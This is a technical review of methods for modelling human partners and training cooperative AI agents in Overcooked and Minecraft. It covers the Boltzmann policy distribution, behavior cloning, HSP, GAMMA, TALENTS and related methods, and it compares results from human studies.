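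Two of the models used only the reward, which was a point for each correct change to the house and a penalty for each wrong one. One came from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness, so it approximates Boltzmann rationality. The other came from AlphaZero, which plans ahead by searching through possible moves. Three more were behavior cloning models, which were trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three each combined one of these cloned models with a search for actions that earn more reward, a method called piKL.

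The table gives the cross-entropy on people building alone and how much of the house each model finished by itself. It includes only the cloned and piKL models trained on all 18 sessions, which predicted people best.

| Model | Cross-entropy | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
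| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| People | – | 42% | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. PPO typically gave it about one in 200,000. The game has more than 20,000 actions, because placing a block in each position counts separately, so guessing evenly among them would give a cross-entropy of about 10. PPO therefore did worse than guessing evenly, even though that guess includes actions that aren't possible at the moment. As in Overcooked, a model of nearly perfect play often gives a high probability to the wrong action.

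The prediction tests in Overcooked measure only how well a model predicts single actions. In a house-building task, doing this well didn't guarantee realistic behavior over a whole session. The best cloned model built much more slowly than people, probably because its small errors accumulated and led it into situations it hadn't seen in training. piKL predicted single actions slightly less well but built at about the same speed as people. When Laidlaw and colleagues made piKL rely more on the cloned model, its predictions improved, with cross-entropy falling to 1.91, but it finished only 65% of the house in ten minutes.

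The cloned models in Minecraft had a memory of earlier steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this lets one model represent a mixture of people. Suppose half of all builders place a block on 60% of their steps and the other half on 20%. A model without memory can only predict the average, 40%, for everyone, but one with memory can adjust its prediction based on a builder's earlier steps. If someone places six blocks in their first ten steps, the odds are about 46 to 1 that they are one of the fast builders, and the prediction for the next step rises to 59%. The BPD's transformer adjusts its predictions in the same way, using what it has learned from simulated people.

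The best cloned model predicted people less well without memory, as its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. It rose to 2.40 when the model kept its memory but did not receive the person's previous action. Some of the benefit of memory may come from recognizing individuals, since there were only five builders and a model may have trained on other sessions by the person it was predicting.

The BPD was not among the eight models. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as earlier evidence that models based purely on reward predict people poorly. The paper did find this for self-play and Boltzmann rationality, but the BPD is also based on reward and predicted people far better. The two reward-based models in Minecraft each follow a single policy and have no memory, so we can't infer from their failure how the BPD would have done. Testing it there would be harder than in Overcooked, because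 every house is a different goal and the network would have to represent a population of builders for each one.

The Minecraft results also raise the question of whether the Overcooked comparison was fair to the cloned model. The BPD's transformer had memory and access to the player's previous action, but the cloned model it nearly matched had neither. Most actions in the recordings are "stay", so knowing that a player has just stayed put is probably a strong clue to what they will do next. With the same information, a cloned model might have beaten the BPD by a wider margin, even with only 24 minutes of play to learn from.

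## Does it help an AI work with a person?

Laidlaw and Dragan also used the BPD to train AI cooks, since a robot that shares a kitchen with someone has to act on its predictions of what that person will do. They measured how much soup the cooks delivered with a simulated person, but did not test them with real people. Other methods have been tested with real people, and some of those also generate their practice partners without human data.

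### Training for an imperfect partner

In a competitive game, a program that assumes perfect play usually does no worse when its opponent makes mistakes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the program picks a move worth 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the opponent makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In a cooperative game, the same assumption can lead to a low score. The program picks a move that would earn the pair 8 points if the person replied perfectly, but the person replies badly and the pair gets 1.

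The remedy is to train the program for the partner it will actually have. Let $J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$ be the expected return when the AI follows $\pi_A$ and the person follows $\pi_H$. If a human model gives a distribution p over the person's policy, the *best response* to that model is

$$\pi_A^* = \arg\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H \sim p}\big[J(\pi_A, \pi_H)\big]$$

For a model with a single policy, such as a behavior cloning model or the maximum-entropy policy, the average has only one term. The AI can then treat the person as part of the kitchen. If the AI takes action a and the person takes action b, the game moves to state s′ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$. Averaging over the person's actions gives

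$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b P(s' \mid s, a, b)\,\pi_H(b \mid s)$$

This is an ordinary one-player task, which PPO can learn. But Carroll and colleagues found that an AI that starts training with a competent simulated person often learns to let that person do all the cooking. In most kitchens, they therefore trained the AI with a copy of itself at first and gradually switched to the simulated person.

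With the BPD, the simulated person's policy changes from game to game but stays the same within a game, so remembering what the person did earlier can help the AI. Suppose an AI and a person play two cooks who meet in a narrow passage ten times in a game, and they earn a point each time they pass without colliding. Half of all people always keep left and the other half always keep right. If the AI must choose a side before it sees the person move, it will average 5 points without memory. With memory, it guesses once and then gets the other nine right, for an average of 9.5. If people instead chose a side at random every time, as they do under Boltzmann rationality, the AI would average 5 points with or without memory.

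### Cloned partners and real people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues compared several kinds of AI cook in five kitchens. Self-play agents trained only with copies of themselves, and population-trained agents trained in groups of three. Human-aware agents trained as best responses to a behavior cloning model made from half of the recorded human games. The researchers cloned a second model from the other half and used it as a *human proxy*, a stand-in for a person during testing.

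The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the proxy, they struggled to match even the score of the first cloned model playing in the AI's place. The human-aware agents did much better with the proxy, though not as well as agents trained with it.

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The human-aware agents scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than it had been with the proxy. The researchers had also discarded 41 games. When they put those games back, the advantage over population training was still statistically significant, but the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

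They suggest that the gap shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always carried soup to the serving area by the same path, even when someone stood in the way. People could learn to step aside, but the proxy never learned. The human-aware agents were less rigid. In Coordination Ring, they kept to the shorter path when fetching soup but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions. Self-play agents kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

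The cloned model may have helped because it acted more randomly than a self-play partner, which gave the AI practice in a wider range of situations, rather than because it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population training should have had the same benefit and didn't. But that is weak evidence, because the population had only three members.

Practice with one cloned model doesn't prepare an agent for everything a person might do, either. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the agents Carroll and colleagues had released, including the human-aware ones, stopped making progress if a person left plates on several counters, even in Cramped Room. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The description includes no count of how often this happened.

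### The BPD as a practice partner

Laidlaw and Dragan ran a similar test in the three kitchens from their prediction experiments. They cloned a human proxy from the games they had set aside for testing. They had each AI cook play 1,000 episodes with this proxy from each arrangement of the two starting positions, and averaged the returns.

They trained one AI as a best response to the maximum-entropy policy, which represents Boltzmann rationality. They trained another as a best response to the BPD, drawing a new policy as its partner for every game. For comparison, they also tested a self-play agent, a human-aware agent and a cloned model in the role of the AI.

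The human-aware agent beat both the self-play agent and the cloned model in every kitchen. The agent trained with the BPD came close to the human-aware agent and did consistently better than the one trained with Boltzmann rationality, which tended to do poorly. The paper's introduction describes the BPD-trained agent as approaching the human-aware one, which is more accurate than the abstract's claim that the BPD enables collaboration "equally as well" as models based on imitation.

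The comparison gave the human-aware agent an advantage. Its practice partner and the proxy were both cloned by the same method from games played by the same group of workers, so they probably resembled each other more than either resembled a real person. The BPD came close to this agent without any human recordings, which is therefore a good result, as far as a test with one simulated person can show.

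Why the BPD helped is less clear. Its simulated people differ from one another and keep their habits throughout a game, unlike those simulated with the maximum-entropy policy. At the same β, the BPD also penalizes recurring mistakes more heavily, so its simulated people may be better cooks. To test whether lasting habits mattered, Laidlaw and Dragan could have trained another agent with a partner who draws a new latent vector at every step, but they don't report doing so. Such a partner would have the same mix of possible actions in each state but no lasting habits.

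### Why memory made no difference

Laidlaw and Dragan trained the BPD's best response both with and without memory. The version without memory acted only on the current state of the kitchen. Using PPO to train the other version to use the whole history worked badly, so they gave it a summary of the history from a recurrent network, which they had already trained to predict the actions of people simulated with the BPD. They also extended its training from 500 rounds to 1,000. It still did about as well as the version without memory.

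This suggests that the AI benefited mainly from practicing with many different partners, rather than from working out which kind it had. Shortening the latent vector made the training partners less varied, and agents trained with them collaborated worse, which also supports this explanation.

Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that the memory version was hard to train. The summary of the history may also have been unreliable, because the recurrent network was trained on games in which both cooks followed the same policy, while in the collaboration test the other cook was the AI.

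In many situations, an AI also doesn't need memory to respond to a partner. If each cook in the narrow passage can see which way the other is moving before choosing a side, an AI without memory scores all 10 points.

Another likely reason is that the proxy is a single policy without memory, cloned from many players. Suppose half of those players always kept left in the passage and half always kept right. If nothing in the current state distinguished the two groups, the cloned model would learn to pick a side at random each time. An AI that could earn 9.5 points with the real players would earn 5 with this proxy, no more than an AI without memory. Cloning can preserve mistakes that most players share, but it averages out the personal habits that an AI with memory is supposed to detect. A fair test of adaptation would use real people or several proxies, each cloned from one person.

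### A partner who only wants tomatoes

*Hidden-Utility Self-Play* (HSP) also needs no human data, but it explains persistent behavior by what a person wants. Yu, Gao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, give each simulated person a private reward. This hidden reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = w \cdot \phi(s, a_1, a_2)$$

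Here φ indicates which events just happened, such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in a pot, and w is the simulated person's weights for those events. In the kitchens with only onions, each weight comes from a short list of values, giving 216 possible combinations. For example, putting an onion in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10, and the official score counts either fully or not at all.

In the first stage, HSP draws 36 sets of weights at random. For each set, it trains a simulated person to maximize the hidden reward alongside an agent that maximizes the official score. Many of these simulated people behave alike, so HSP keeps the 18 that differ most in how often they cause each event. It adds 18 partners trained to maximize the official score, some only partly. In the second stage, a new agent with memory plays with partners drawn at random from this pool and learns to maximize the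 official score.

The main example is a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Onion soup and tomato soup are each worth 20 points, but onion soup is the better choice because fetching tomatoes takes much more walking. A soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. If every partner in the training pool pursues the official score, they all learn to cook onion soup. An agent trained only with them will add onions to a pot that a person has started filling with tomatoes, which ruins the soup.

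Yu and colleagues tested this with a scripted partner that only ever put tomatoes in pots. HSP averaged 277.9 points, or about 14 soups. The three rival methods, whose pools contained only partners that pursued the official score, averaged 15.6, 20.1 and 23.3, or about one soup each. The script was not in HSP's pool, but the events that HSP could reward included ones involving tomatoes. The result therefore shows that HSP can handle a new partner whose kind of preference its designers had anticipated. With scripted partners in the onion-only kitchens, HSP's advantage was much smaller, and in one case a rival scored slightly higher.

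### Where cloned players and real players disagree

Yu and colleagues also ran a study with 60 volunteers, 12 in each of five kitchens. More than 90% of them had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with four AI partners and ranked them, then tried to score as many points as possible. The researchers slowed the AI down because people in earlier trials had disliked partners that were much faster than them.

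The volunteers preferred HSP overall, though in Coordination Ring they ranked another method higher. The table shows average scores across the two starting positions in two kitchens where the researchers tested the same four methods with both cloned proxies and people. Fictitious co-play gets its variety from different random starts and half-trained partners, maximum-entropy population training adds a bonus for varied actions, and trajectory diversity rewards partners for producing different games.

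| Training method | Coordination Ring, proxy | Coordination Ring, people | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 161 | 183 | 94 | 123 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 163 | 188 | 110 | 136 |
| Trajectory diversity | 146 | 181 | 57 | 109 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 160 | 187 | 107 | 157 |

In Counter Circuit, HSP did not appear better than maximum-entropy population training when tested with the proxy, but with people it delivered about one more soup per game. Trajectory diversity scored 53 points below the maximum-entropy population with the proxy, but only 27 points below it with people. The smaller gap with people is consistent with Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that people adapt to a difficult partner.

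The proxies' behavior also varied less than people's. For each game, Yu and colleagues measured what share of the onions a player put in pots and what share of the soups that player delivered. Human players ranged widely, from those who did most of the cooking to those who did most of the delivering. The cloned models covered only part of that range. An AI could therefore do well with such a proxy and still fail with someone who only wants to deliver soup.

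This is a problem for the BPD's collaboration test, whose proxy was also a cloned model. The proxy could have hidden an advantage of the BPD over human-aware training as easily as a disadvantage. Laidlaw and Dragan defend their choice by noting that scores with the proxy correlated well with scores with people in Carroll and colleagues' study. But the methods in that study differed greatly, and the table suggests that a proxy is less reliable when the methods are close.

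The result in Distant Tomato was also less dramatic with people than with the scripted partner. HSP was the only method that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already had some, which it did 1.4 times per game on average. However, its average score of about 319 was the lowest of the four methods, and the highest was 336. Scores varied so much between games that this difference may mean nothing, but there is no sign of the huge advantage HSP had with the script. The volunteers were trying to score as many points as possible, and few people doing that would insist on tomatoes.

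### What each method counts as a mistake

The BPD assumes that everyone wants what the official score rewards. It therefore treats a person who only cooks tomatoes as repeating a mistake, and the more a habit lowers the score, the less likely the BPD makes it. A habit that lowers βJ by 10 makes a policy about 22,000 times less likely than an equally typical policy without it. HSP assumes the same person is doing exactly what they want, so making less soup doesn't reduce their chance of entering the pool. HSP can therefore prepare an AI for habits that lower the score so much that the BPD would almost never produce them.

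HSP also applies a person's preferences across situations. If someone likes tomatoes, the same weight applies to tomatoes everywhere in the kitchen. The exact BPD doesn't link similar states in this way, although the network that approximates it may.

However, HSP can represent only biases that its list of events can express. Someone who always turns the wrong way at one counter doesn't fit any listed event, whereas the BPD can represent any habit in any state. In principle, some hidden reward would fit that person, but not one built from a short list of events. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the events takes knowledge of the game. HSP also requires more computation. Its 36 biased partners need 10 million simulated steps each, or about 360 million per kitchen, compared with 50 million for the whole BPD.

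The two approaches also differ in what they let an AI do with its beliefs about a person. Laidlaw and Dragan object that methods based on a pool of partners don't define an explicit model of people, so they can't be used directly to predict actions or infer preferences. This limitation matters if a robot has to explain or check its forecasts, but not if it only needs to be a good partner.

### Adapting to real people

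Two other methods offer better evidence on whether an AI gains from identifying what kind of partner it has. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) created varied partners by mixing the action probabilities of several policies with random weights. It also trained a classifier to label a partner's skill as low, medium or high based on earlier games, and the AI used this label when choosing its actions. In tests with a human proxy, removing the mixing lowered the average score by about 18 points, and removing the classifier lowered it by about 14. Varied practice and adaptation both seem to have helped, each by a little less than one soup.

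With 15 human players, PECAN scored higher than maximum-entropy population training, and the players found it more adaptive. But people can use that word loosely. In one demonstration, a person blocked the way to the onions on the right. PECAN's agent turned around and fetched onions from the left, while the rival agent stood and waited. An AI can do this without remembering anything about the person, because the current state shows that the way is blocked.

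*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports a larger test with people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained six partners by self-play in thousands of randomly generated kitchens and kept an early, a middle and a late version of each. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again in many kitchens. The agent has a memory, and during training it had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does.

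Seventy-three people were each assigned to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and played one short game with each of six AI partners. The new agent scored significantly higher than all five others, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained specifically for them. People also rated it as the most adaptive, and as less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

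More varied partners can't fully explain this result. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each method's pool differed in the actions they chose in the same state. In both kitchens that people played, Zhang and colleagues' pool was the least varied of the four. In Coordination Ring, it scored 0.245, compared with 0.384 to 0.456 for the others. Practice in many kitchens probably made up for this. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of working with a partner.

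The agent also seems to adapt during a game. A simple classifier could predict from the agent's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The agent's actions also changed with its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needed one more onion and the right-hand pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot and leave the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it tended to go to the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

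Here the agent adapts to its partner's general skill. Zhang and colleagues note that its internal state doesn't capture more specific information about what a particular partner intends to do. A skilled cook who always goes the wrong way around one counter would look to the agent much like any other skilled cook. The BPD was designed for this kind of persistent mistake, but none of these studies tested it with human players.

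## What changes when the distribution of policies is learned from recorded play?

The BPD uses a reward function to derive which policies a person is likely to follow. Other models also assume that each person has one hidden policy, but they learn the distribution of policies from recorded games played by people or simulated cooks. In these models, a habit is common if it is common in the recordings, however much reward it loses.

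### A hidden vector for each recorded player

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, built a model of this kind for Overcooked and called the method GAMMA. It uses a *variational autoencoder*, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder takes a player's states and actions from a recorded game and returns a normal distribution over a latent vector z of 16 numbers. The decoder takes a value of z drawn from that distribution, along with everything the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action. For each recorded trajectory τ, training maximizes

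$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

Here q is the encoder, p is the decoder and $h_t$ is the player's history up to time t, including the current state. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps the encodings close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution decodes to a plausible new player. The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, evidently by mistake.

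In the commuter example, suppose half of the recorded commuters always take route A, the other half always take B, and each recording covers four mornings. A model with neither z nor memory gives the two routes even odds, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69, each morning and 2.77 in total. If z indicates the commuter's group, the decoder can predict all four mornings. With λ = 1, the penalty for this information is at least 0.69, so using z lowers the total loss. If each recording covered only one morning, z would reduce the prediction loss by 0.69 but add a penalty at least as large. Training therefore favors using z for patterns that recur within a recording, as persistent mistakes do.

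GAMMA's decoder also has memory, so it can repeat the first morning's route on the other three without z. If it does, z again saves only 0.69. The simulated commuter would still take the same route every morning, but z might not determine which one. Liang and colleagues adjust λ during training and choose a version of the model whose average divergence is near a target, usually 32, which should keep z in use.

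To train an AI cook, GAMMA draws a new z for each game, keeps it for the whole game and trains the AI as a best response to the resulting partners. Most versions of GAMMA learned from 100,000 games between simulated cooks. When some human games are available, Liang and colleagues average their encodings to get $\bar z$ and draw partners from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z, I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. They also train the decoder further on the human games. Centering the distribution on $\bar z$ moves the simulated partners toward the average person but doesn't account for how people differ. If half of all people had encodings near 2 and the other half near −2, the average would be about 0 and the sampling would barely change.

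### Tests with 80 people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play one-minute games with nine AI cooks in random order. They used two kitchens. Counter Circuit is a ring around a long central counter, and cooks can pass ingredients across it. Multi-strategy Counter adds tomatoes, and a cook can ruin the soup by putting the wrong ingredient in a pot.

The table shows average scores with and without GAMMA for each source of training partners. CoMeDi builds a population whose members score badly with one another, and it includes safeguards against deliberate sabotage.

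| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, without GAMMA | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Multi-strategy, without GAMMA | Multi-strategy, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population plus human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

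GAMMA raised the average score for every simulated population, although the gain for the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. The results for human recordings are more relevant to the idea that each person has one hidden policy. Without GAMMA, the training partner was a single behavior cloning model, which averages the behavior of different people. Replacing it with a distribution over people helped a little in Counter Circuit and appeared to hurt in Multi-strategy Counter. The 15 recorded games for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for Multi-strategy Counter may be too few to learn how people differ.

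Combining the simulated population with human recordings gave the highest scores in both kitchens. The paper reports gains of 60% and 43% over the most competitive alternatives, but the scores in its table imply gains over the best method without GAMMA of 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in Multi-strategy Counter, the latter not significant (p = 0.43). Small datasets also made this combination fragile. In an earlier round of testing in Multi-strategy Counter, further training on human games gave a score of 104 when only the decoder was trained and 34 when both networks were.

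GAMMA also can't generate strategies that are missing from its data. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't either, and the AI trained with them scored poorly with people.

### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA draws its training partners at random, so an AI may spend much of its training with partners it already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added a second network that searches for values of z that cause trouble. They call the method GOAT. The search network is rewarded for *regret*, the gap between what a partner scores with a copy of itself and what it scores with the AI:

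$$\text{regret}(z) = J(\pi_z, \pi_z) - J(\pi_A, \pi_z)$$

A partner that scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the AI has a regret of 60. The search moves toward partners with high regret, the AI learns to work with them, and the search then looks for others. The decoder stays fixed throughout, so the search can choose among the learned partners but can't train them to sabotage the game.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tried a search that simply minimized the team's score. It mostly settled on one region of z, where partners did things like stand still in a corner. Using regret avoids this because a partner that scores nothing with its own copy can't have positive regret. But this also excludes some useful partners, such as a player who delivers soup but never makes any. That player would score nothing with a copy but could do well with an AI that cooks. Yu and colleagues found that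 some real players mostly make soup or mostly deliver it.

In a study with 40 people, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA in Multi-strategy Counter and about the same in Counter Circuit. The study used the version of GAMMA trained only on a simulated population, not the stronger one that also used human games. The significance tests are hard to believe. One p-value is about $10^{-181}$, which would require a t statistic above 1,000 with at most 40 games per method. The analysis probably treated many measurements from the same person as independent. Liang and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-100}$, which raise the same concern.

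### Identifying the partner during play

GAMMA and GOAT use z only to create training partners, so the AI receives no estimate of a real person's z when it plays with them. Liang and colleagues tried giving the AI its partner's z as an extra input. It learned faster at first but then got worse, apparently because it relied too heavily on the encoder's output.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a different method, TALENTS, in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. They argue that an encoder trained on simulated play can give misleading values for real people, so after training a variational autoencoder, they sort its encodings into a few clusters and treat each cluster as a type of partner. The AI learns a different way of playing with each type. During a game, the decoder predicts what each type would do next, and the AI compares these predictions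 with what the partner actually does.

Each of the M types has a weight $w_c$, and all the weights start out equal. After the partner takes action a in state s, the update has two steps:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p(a \mid z_c, s)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\varepsilon}{M}$$

The first step shifts weight toward the types that predicted the action well. The second, called *fixed share*, takes a fraction ε of the total weight and divides it equally among the types, so no type is ruled out. The AI then plays its response to the type with the highest weight. With η = 1 and ε = 0, the two steps reduce to Bayes' rule for a partner who never changes, which is how the BPD also models the partner.

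This is an example of *regret minimization*. Unlike in GOAT, regret here is the gap between the method's total prediction loss and that of the best sequence of types chosen in hindsight, with a limited number of switches. If ε is well chosen, the average gap per step shrinks toward zero over a long game with few switches. This guarantee covers how well the method predicts the partner, not how much soup the pair makes.

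Li and colleagues set η to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, so earlier actions quickly lose influence. When the weights are nearly equal, each update shrinks the differences between them by about 40%, and an action from ten updates ago keeps less than 1% of its original influence. In effect, the method identifies what the partner is doing now rather than a habit that shows up once a minute.

The method was tested in a harder version of Overcooked with two dishes and time limits on orders. In one kitchen, the standard criterion for choosing the number of clusters gave 11, and the AI averaged 866 points with simulated partners. With a single cluster, which leaves nothing to identify, it averaged 651. Scores didn't rise steadily with the number of clusters, since two gave 702 and four gave 620.

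In the human study, 119 people were each assigned to one of three kitchens and played a four-minute game with each of three AI cooks. TALENTS scored significantly higher overall than both GAMMA and an ordinary best response to the same simulated population. People also rated it as more fluent and trustworthy than the ordinary best response. An AI that adjusted to its partner did better here, unlike in Laidlaw and Dragan's test with a cloned partner. But TALENTS differs from GAMMA in several ways, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from identifying the partner.

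Both latent-strategy methods did worse than the ordinary best response with simulated partners in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither cook can make soup alone. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the generated partners were too unhelpful for the AI to earn much reward to learn from.

### Rewards or recordings

The table compares the BPD with GAMMA trained on each kind of recording.

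| | BPD | GAMMA, simulated play | GAMMA, human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to model people | Reward function and simulator | Games between simulated cooks | Games between people |
| What makes a habit common | High return and the base measure | How often the simulated cooks show it | How often the recorded people show it |
| Work for a new kitchen | Train the distribution again | Train new cooks, record them, train the model | Record people, train the model |

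The simulated version of GAMMA still needs a reward function, because its simulated cooks were trained to maximize one. It doesn't save computation either. At the usual 400 steps each, 100,000 recorded games take 40 million simulated steps, not counting those used to train the simulated cooks, which is close to the 50 million for the whole BPD. Laidlaw and Dragan's approach is therefore simpler for a kitchen where nobody has played yet. They also point out that in other environments, a reward function with a simple form can be learned from a small amount of human data.

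Human recordings can show that many people share a habit that greatly reduces reward, which the BPD would treat as very unlikely. In Multi-strategy Counter, an AI trained with a single cloned human partner scored 85 with real people, more than any AI trained directly with a simulated population. The recordings probably captured something about how people handle two recipes that was missing from the simulated cooks.

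It is less clear whether z captures error, style or skill. Training rewards the model for predicting actions, whatever their cause. The fictitious co-play population includes partly trained cooks, so z probably reflects skill there. Li and colleagues' main population has cooks that prefer different tasks, such as chopping or washing, so z probably reflects those preferences. With human recordings, z could reflect a mixture of speed, skill, preferences and persistent mistakes.

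In the BPD, every simulated person has the same goal, so z can't represent differences in what people want. It can still mix habits that hurt performance with harmless ones, such as which side a person usually takes to pass the obstacle in the apple-picking grid.

One could test whether a model captures personal mistakes by encoding the first half of someone's game and checking whether the player simulated from it makes the same mistakes as that person in the second half. Liang, Chaudhary, Li and their colleagues mainly judge their models by how well the resulting AI cooks.

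### Partners who change strategy

Each of these training partners follows one z for a whole game, but real people may not. Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose during their study, as expected, since about half had little experience with Overcooked.

Li and colleagues tested a sudden change by replacing the AI's partner with a different one after 1,200 of the game's 2,400 steps. Without fixed share, the AI failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half. If each step favors the current partner's type by the same amount, then without forgetting, the evidence for the two types becomes equal only when the game ends. The BPD would be slow for the same reason. Fixed share always keeps some weight on the new type, from which it can recover, and with it the AI switched its belief to the new type.

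*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler way to forget the past. Its transformer takes the last five games with the current partner as input and chooses the AI's next action, with no z and no change to its weights. It learned from 36 agents, each trained to work with a particular partner. Most of those partners had hidden preferences like those in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. When the researchers switched its partner, CooT needed between one and six games to reach its usual score with the new one, 3.7 on average. After five games with the new partner, the input no longer includes any with the old one, so the slower recoveries may mostly reflect the time it takes for the old games to drop out. CooT performed worse when it kept more than five games, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated information.

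Thirty-six people also played eight games in a row with each of four AI cooks. CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53 for the next best, and half of the participants chose it as the best partner. Participants rated its adaptivity at 3.1, only slightly higher than the 2.9 they gave maximum-entropy population training.

Neither method separates a brief change of task from a change in the person. Someone who puts down a knife to wash plates hasn't become a different cook. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, model this with two time scales. They assume that the partner is carrying out one *skill*, such as chopping or washing, and that this skill stays fixed only within a short window of recent steps. The window starts when the partner finishes the previous skill, and has a maximum length. The probability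 of skill ψ is

$$b(\psi) \propto \big(C(\psi) + 1\big)\prod_{k \in \text{window}} p(a_k \mid s_k, \psi)$$

where C(ψ) is the number of times the partner seems to have completed that skill earlier in the game. This is the same counting rule as the urn that gains a ball after every trip. It gives the model a slow memory of the partner's habits, while the product over the window follows what they are doing now.

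Suppose there are only two skills, and the partner has washed plates six times and chopped twice. Before the next action, the model gives washing a probability of 70%. The partner then takes two actions, each with a probability of 0.5 under the chopping skill and 0.1 under the washing skill. The probability of chopping rises from 30% to 68% after the first action and 91% after the second. If the model assumed one fixed skill for the whole game, the new evidence would have to outweigh all the earlier evidence for washing before the model favored chopping.

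A language model uses these probabilities to choose the AI's skill. The AI normally finishes one skill before choosing another, but it stops early if the partner's actions are very unlikely under a guess that had been stable and confident. Goel and colleagues compared this agent with an earlier language-model agent, ProAgent, in simulated games. In the Open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's skill correctly 79% and 78% of the time. But at 41% of decision points, ProAgent guessed correctly and still chose or continued an unsuitable skill, compared with 20% for the new agent.

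The new agent also needed little replanning. With one group of partners in the Open kitchen, it replanned twice per game and earned 1,533 points, about the same as under rules that triggered replanning 43 to 169 times. Even so, GAMMA or TALENTS outscored it in seven of nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the language models that did the planning, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so a newer model might do better. They did not test the agent with people.

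### Partners who adapt to the AI

A person may also change their behavior in response to the AI. If the person and the AI each wait to see what the other will cook, nothing gets made, and if they switch to each other's recipes at the same moment, they still disagree. An AI that has practiced only with partners who ignore it has never faced these problems.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in levels. Level-0 cooks follow fixed policies and don't react to their partner. Level-1 cooks learn to work with several level-0 cooks, so they have to find out which recipe their partner is making. The level-2 agent, which will work with people, then trains with a set of level-1 cooks whose policies no longer change. Those cooks still react to their partner during a game, because reacting is part of the policy they learned.

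The test is a version of Overcooked with three recipes, in which both cooks must contribute an ingredient to the same dish. Level-1 cooks learned to wait for their level-0 partner to commit to a recipe, and did so in 86% of games. The level-2 agent learned to commit first, and did so in 80% of games with level-1 cooks, who usually followed.

Biswas and colleagues trained six kinds of agent in two ways, once with only level-0 cooks and once with nested training. In games with unfamiliar level-1 cooks, the agents trained only with level-0 cooks succeeded 35% to 63% of the time, compared with 68% to 92% after nested training. The agent designed for the method reached 82%, but three of the other five did better (83%, 87% and 92%), so most of the improvement came from the training partners rather than the agent's design.

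Adaptive agents trained together in pairs from scratch succeeded in every game with their training partner but in only 19% of games with unfamiliar partners. They had developed private conventions, and some unfamiliar pairs failed even when both agents had learned to make the same recipe. Nested training makes such conventions less likely because the lower-level cooks can't change to suit the agent that is learning.

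In a study with 25 people, the nested agent and its partner completed 80% of dishes, compared with 52% for PACE, an earlier method that tries to identify its partner. Each person played two rounds of five games with each agent. Within a round, the success rate rose with the nested agent and stayed flat with PACE.

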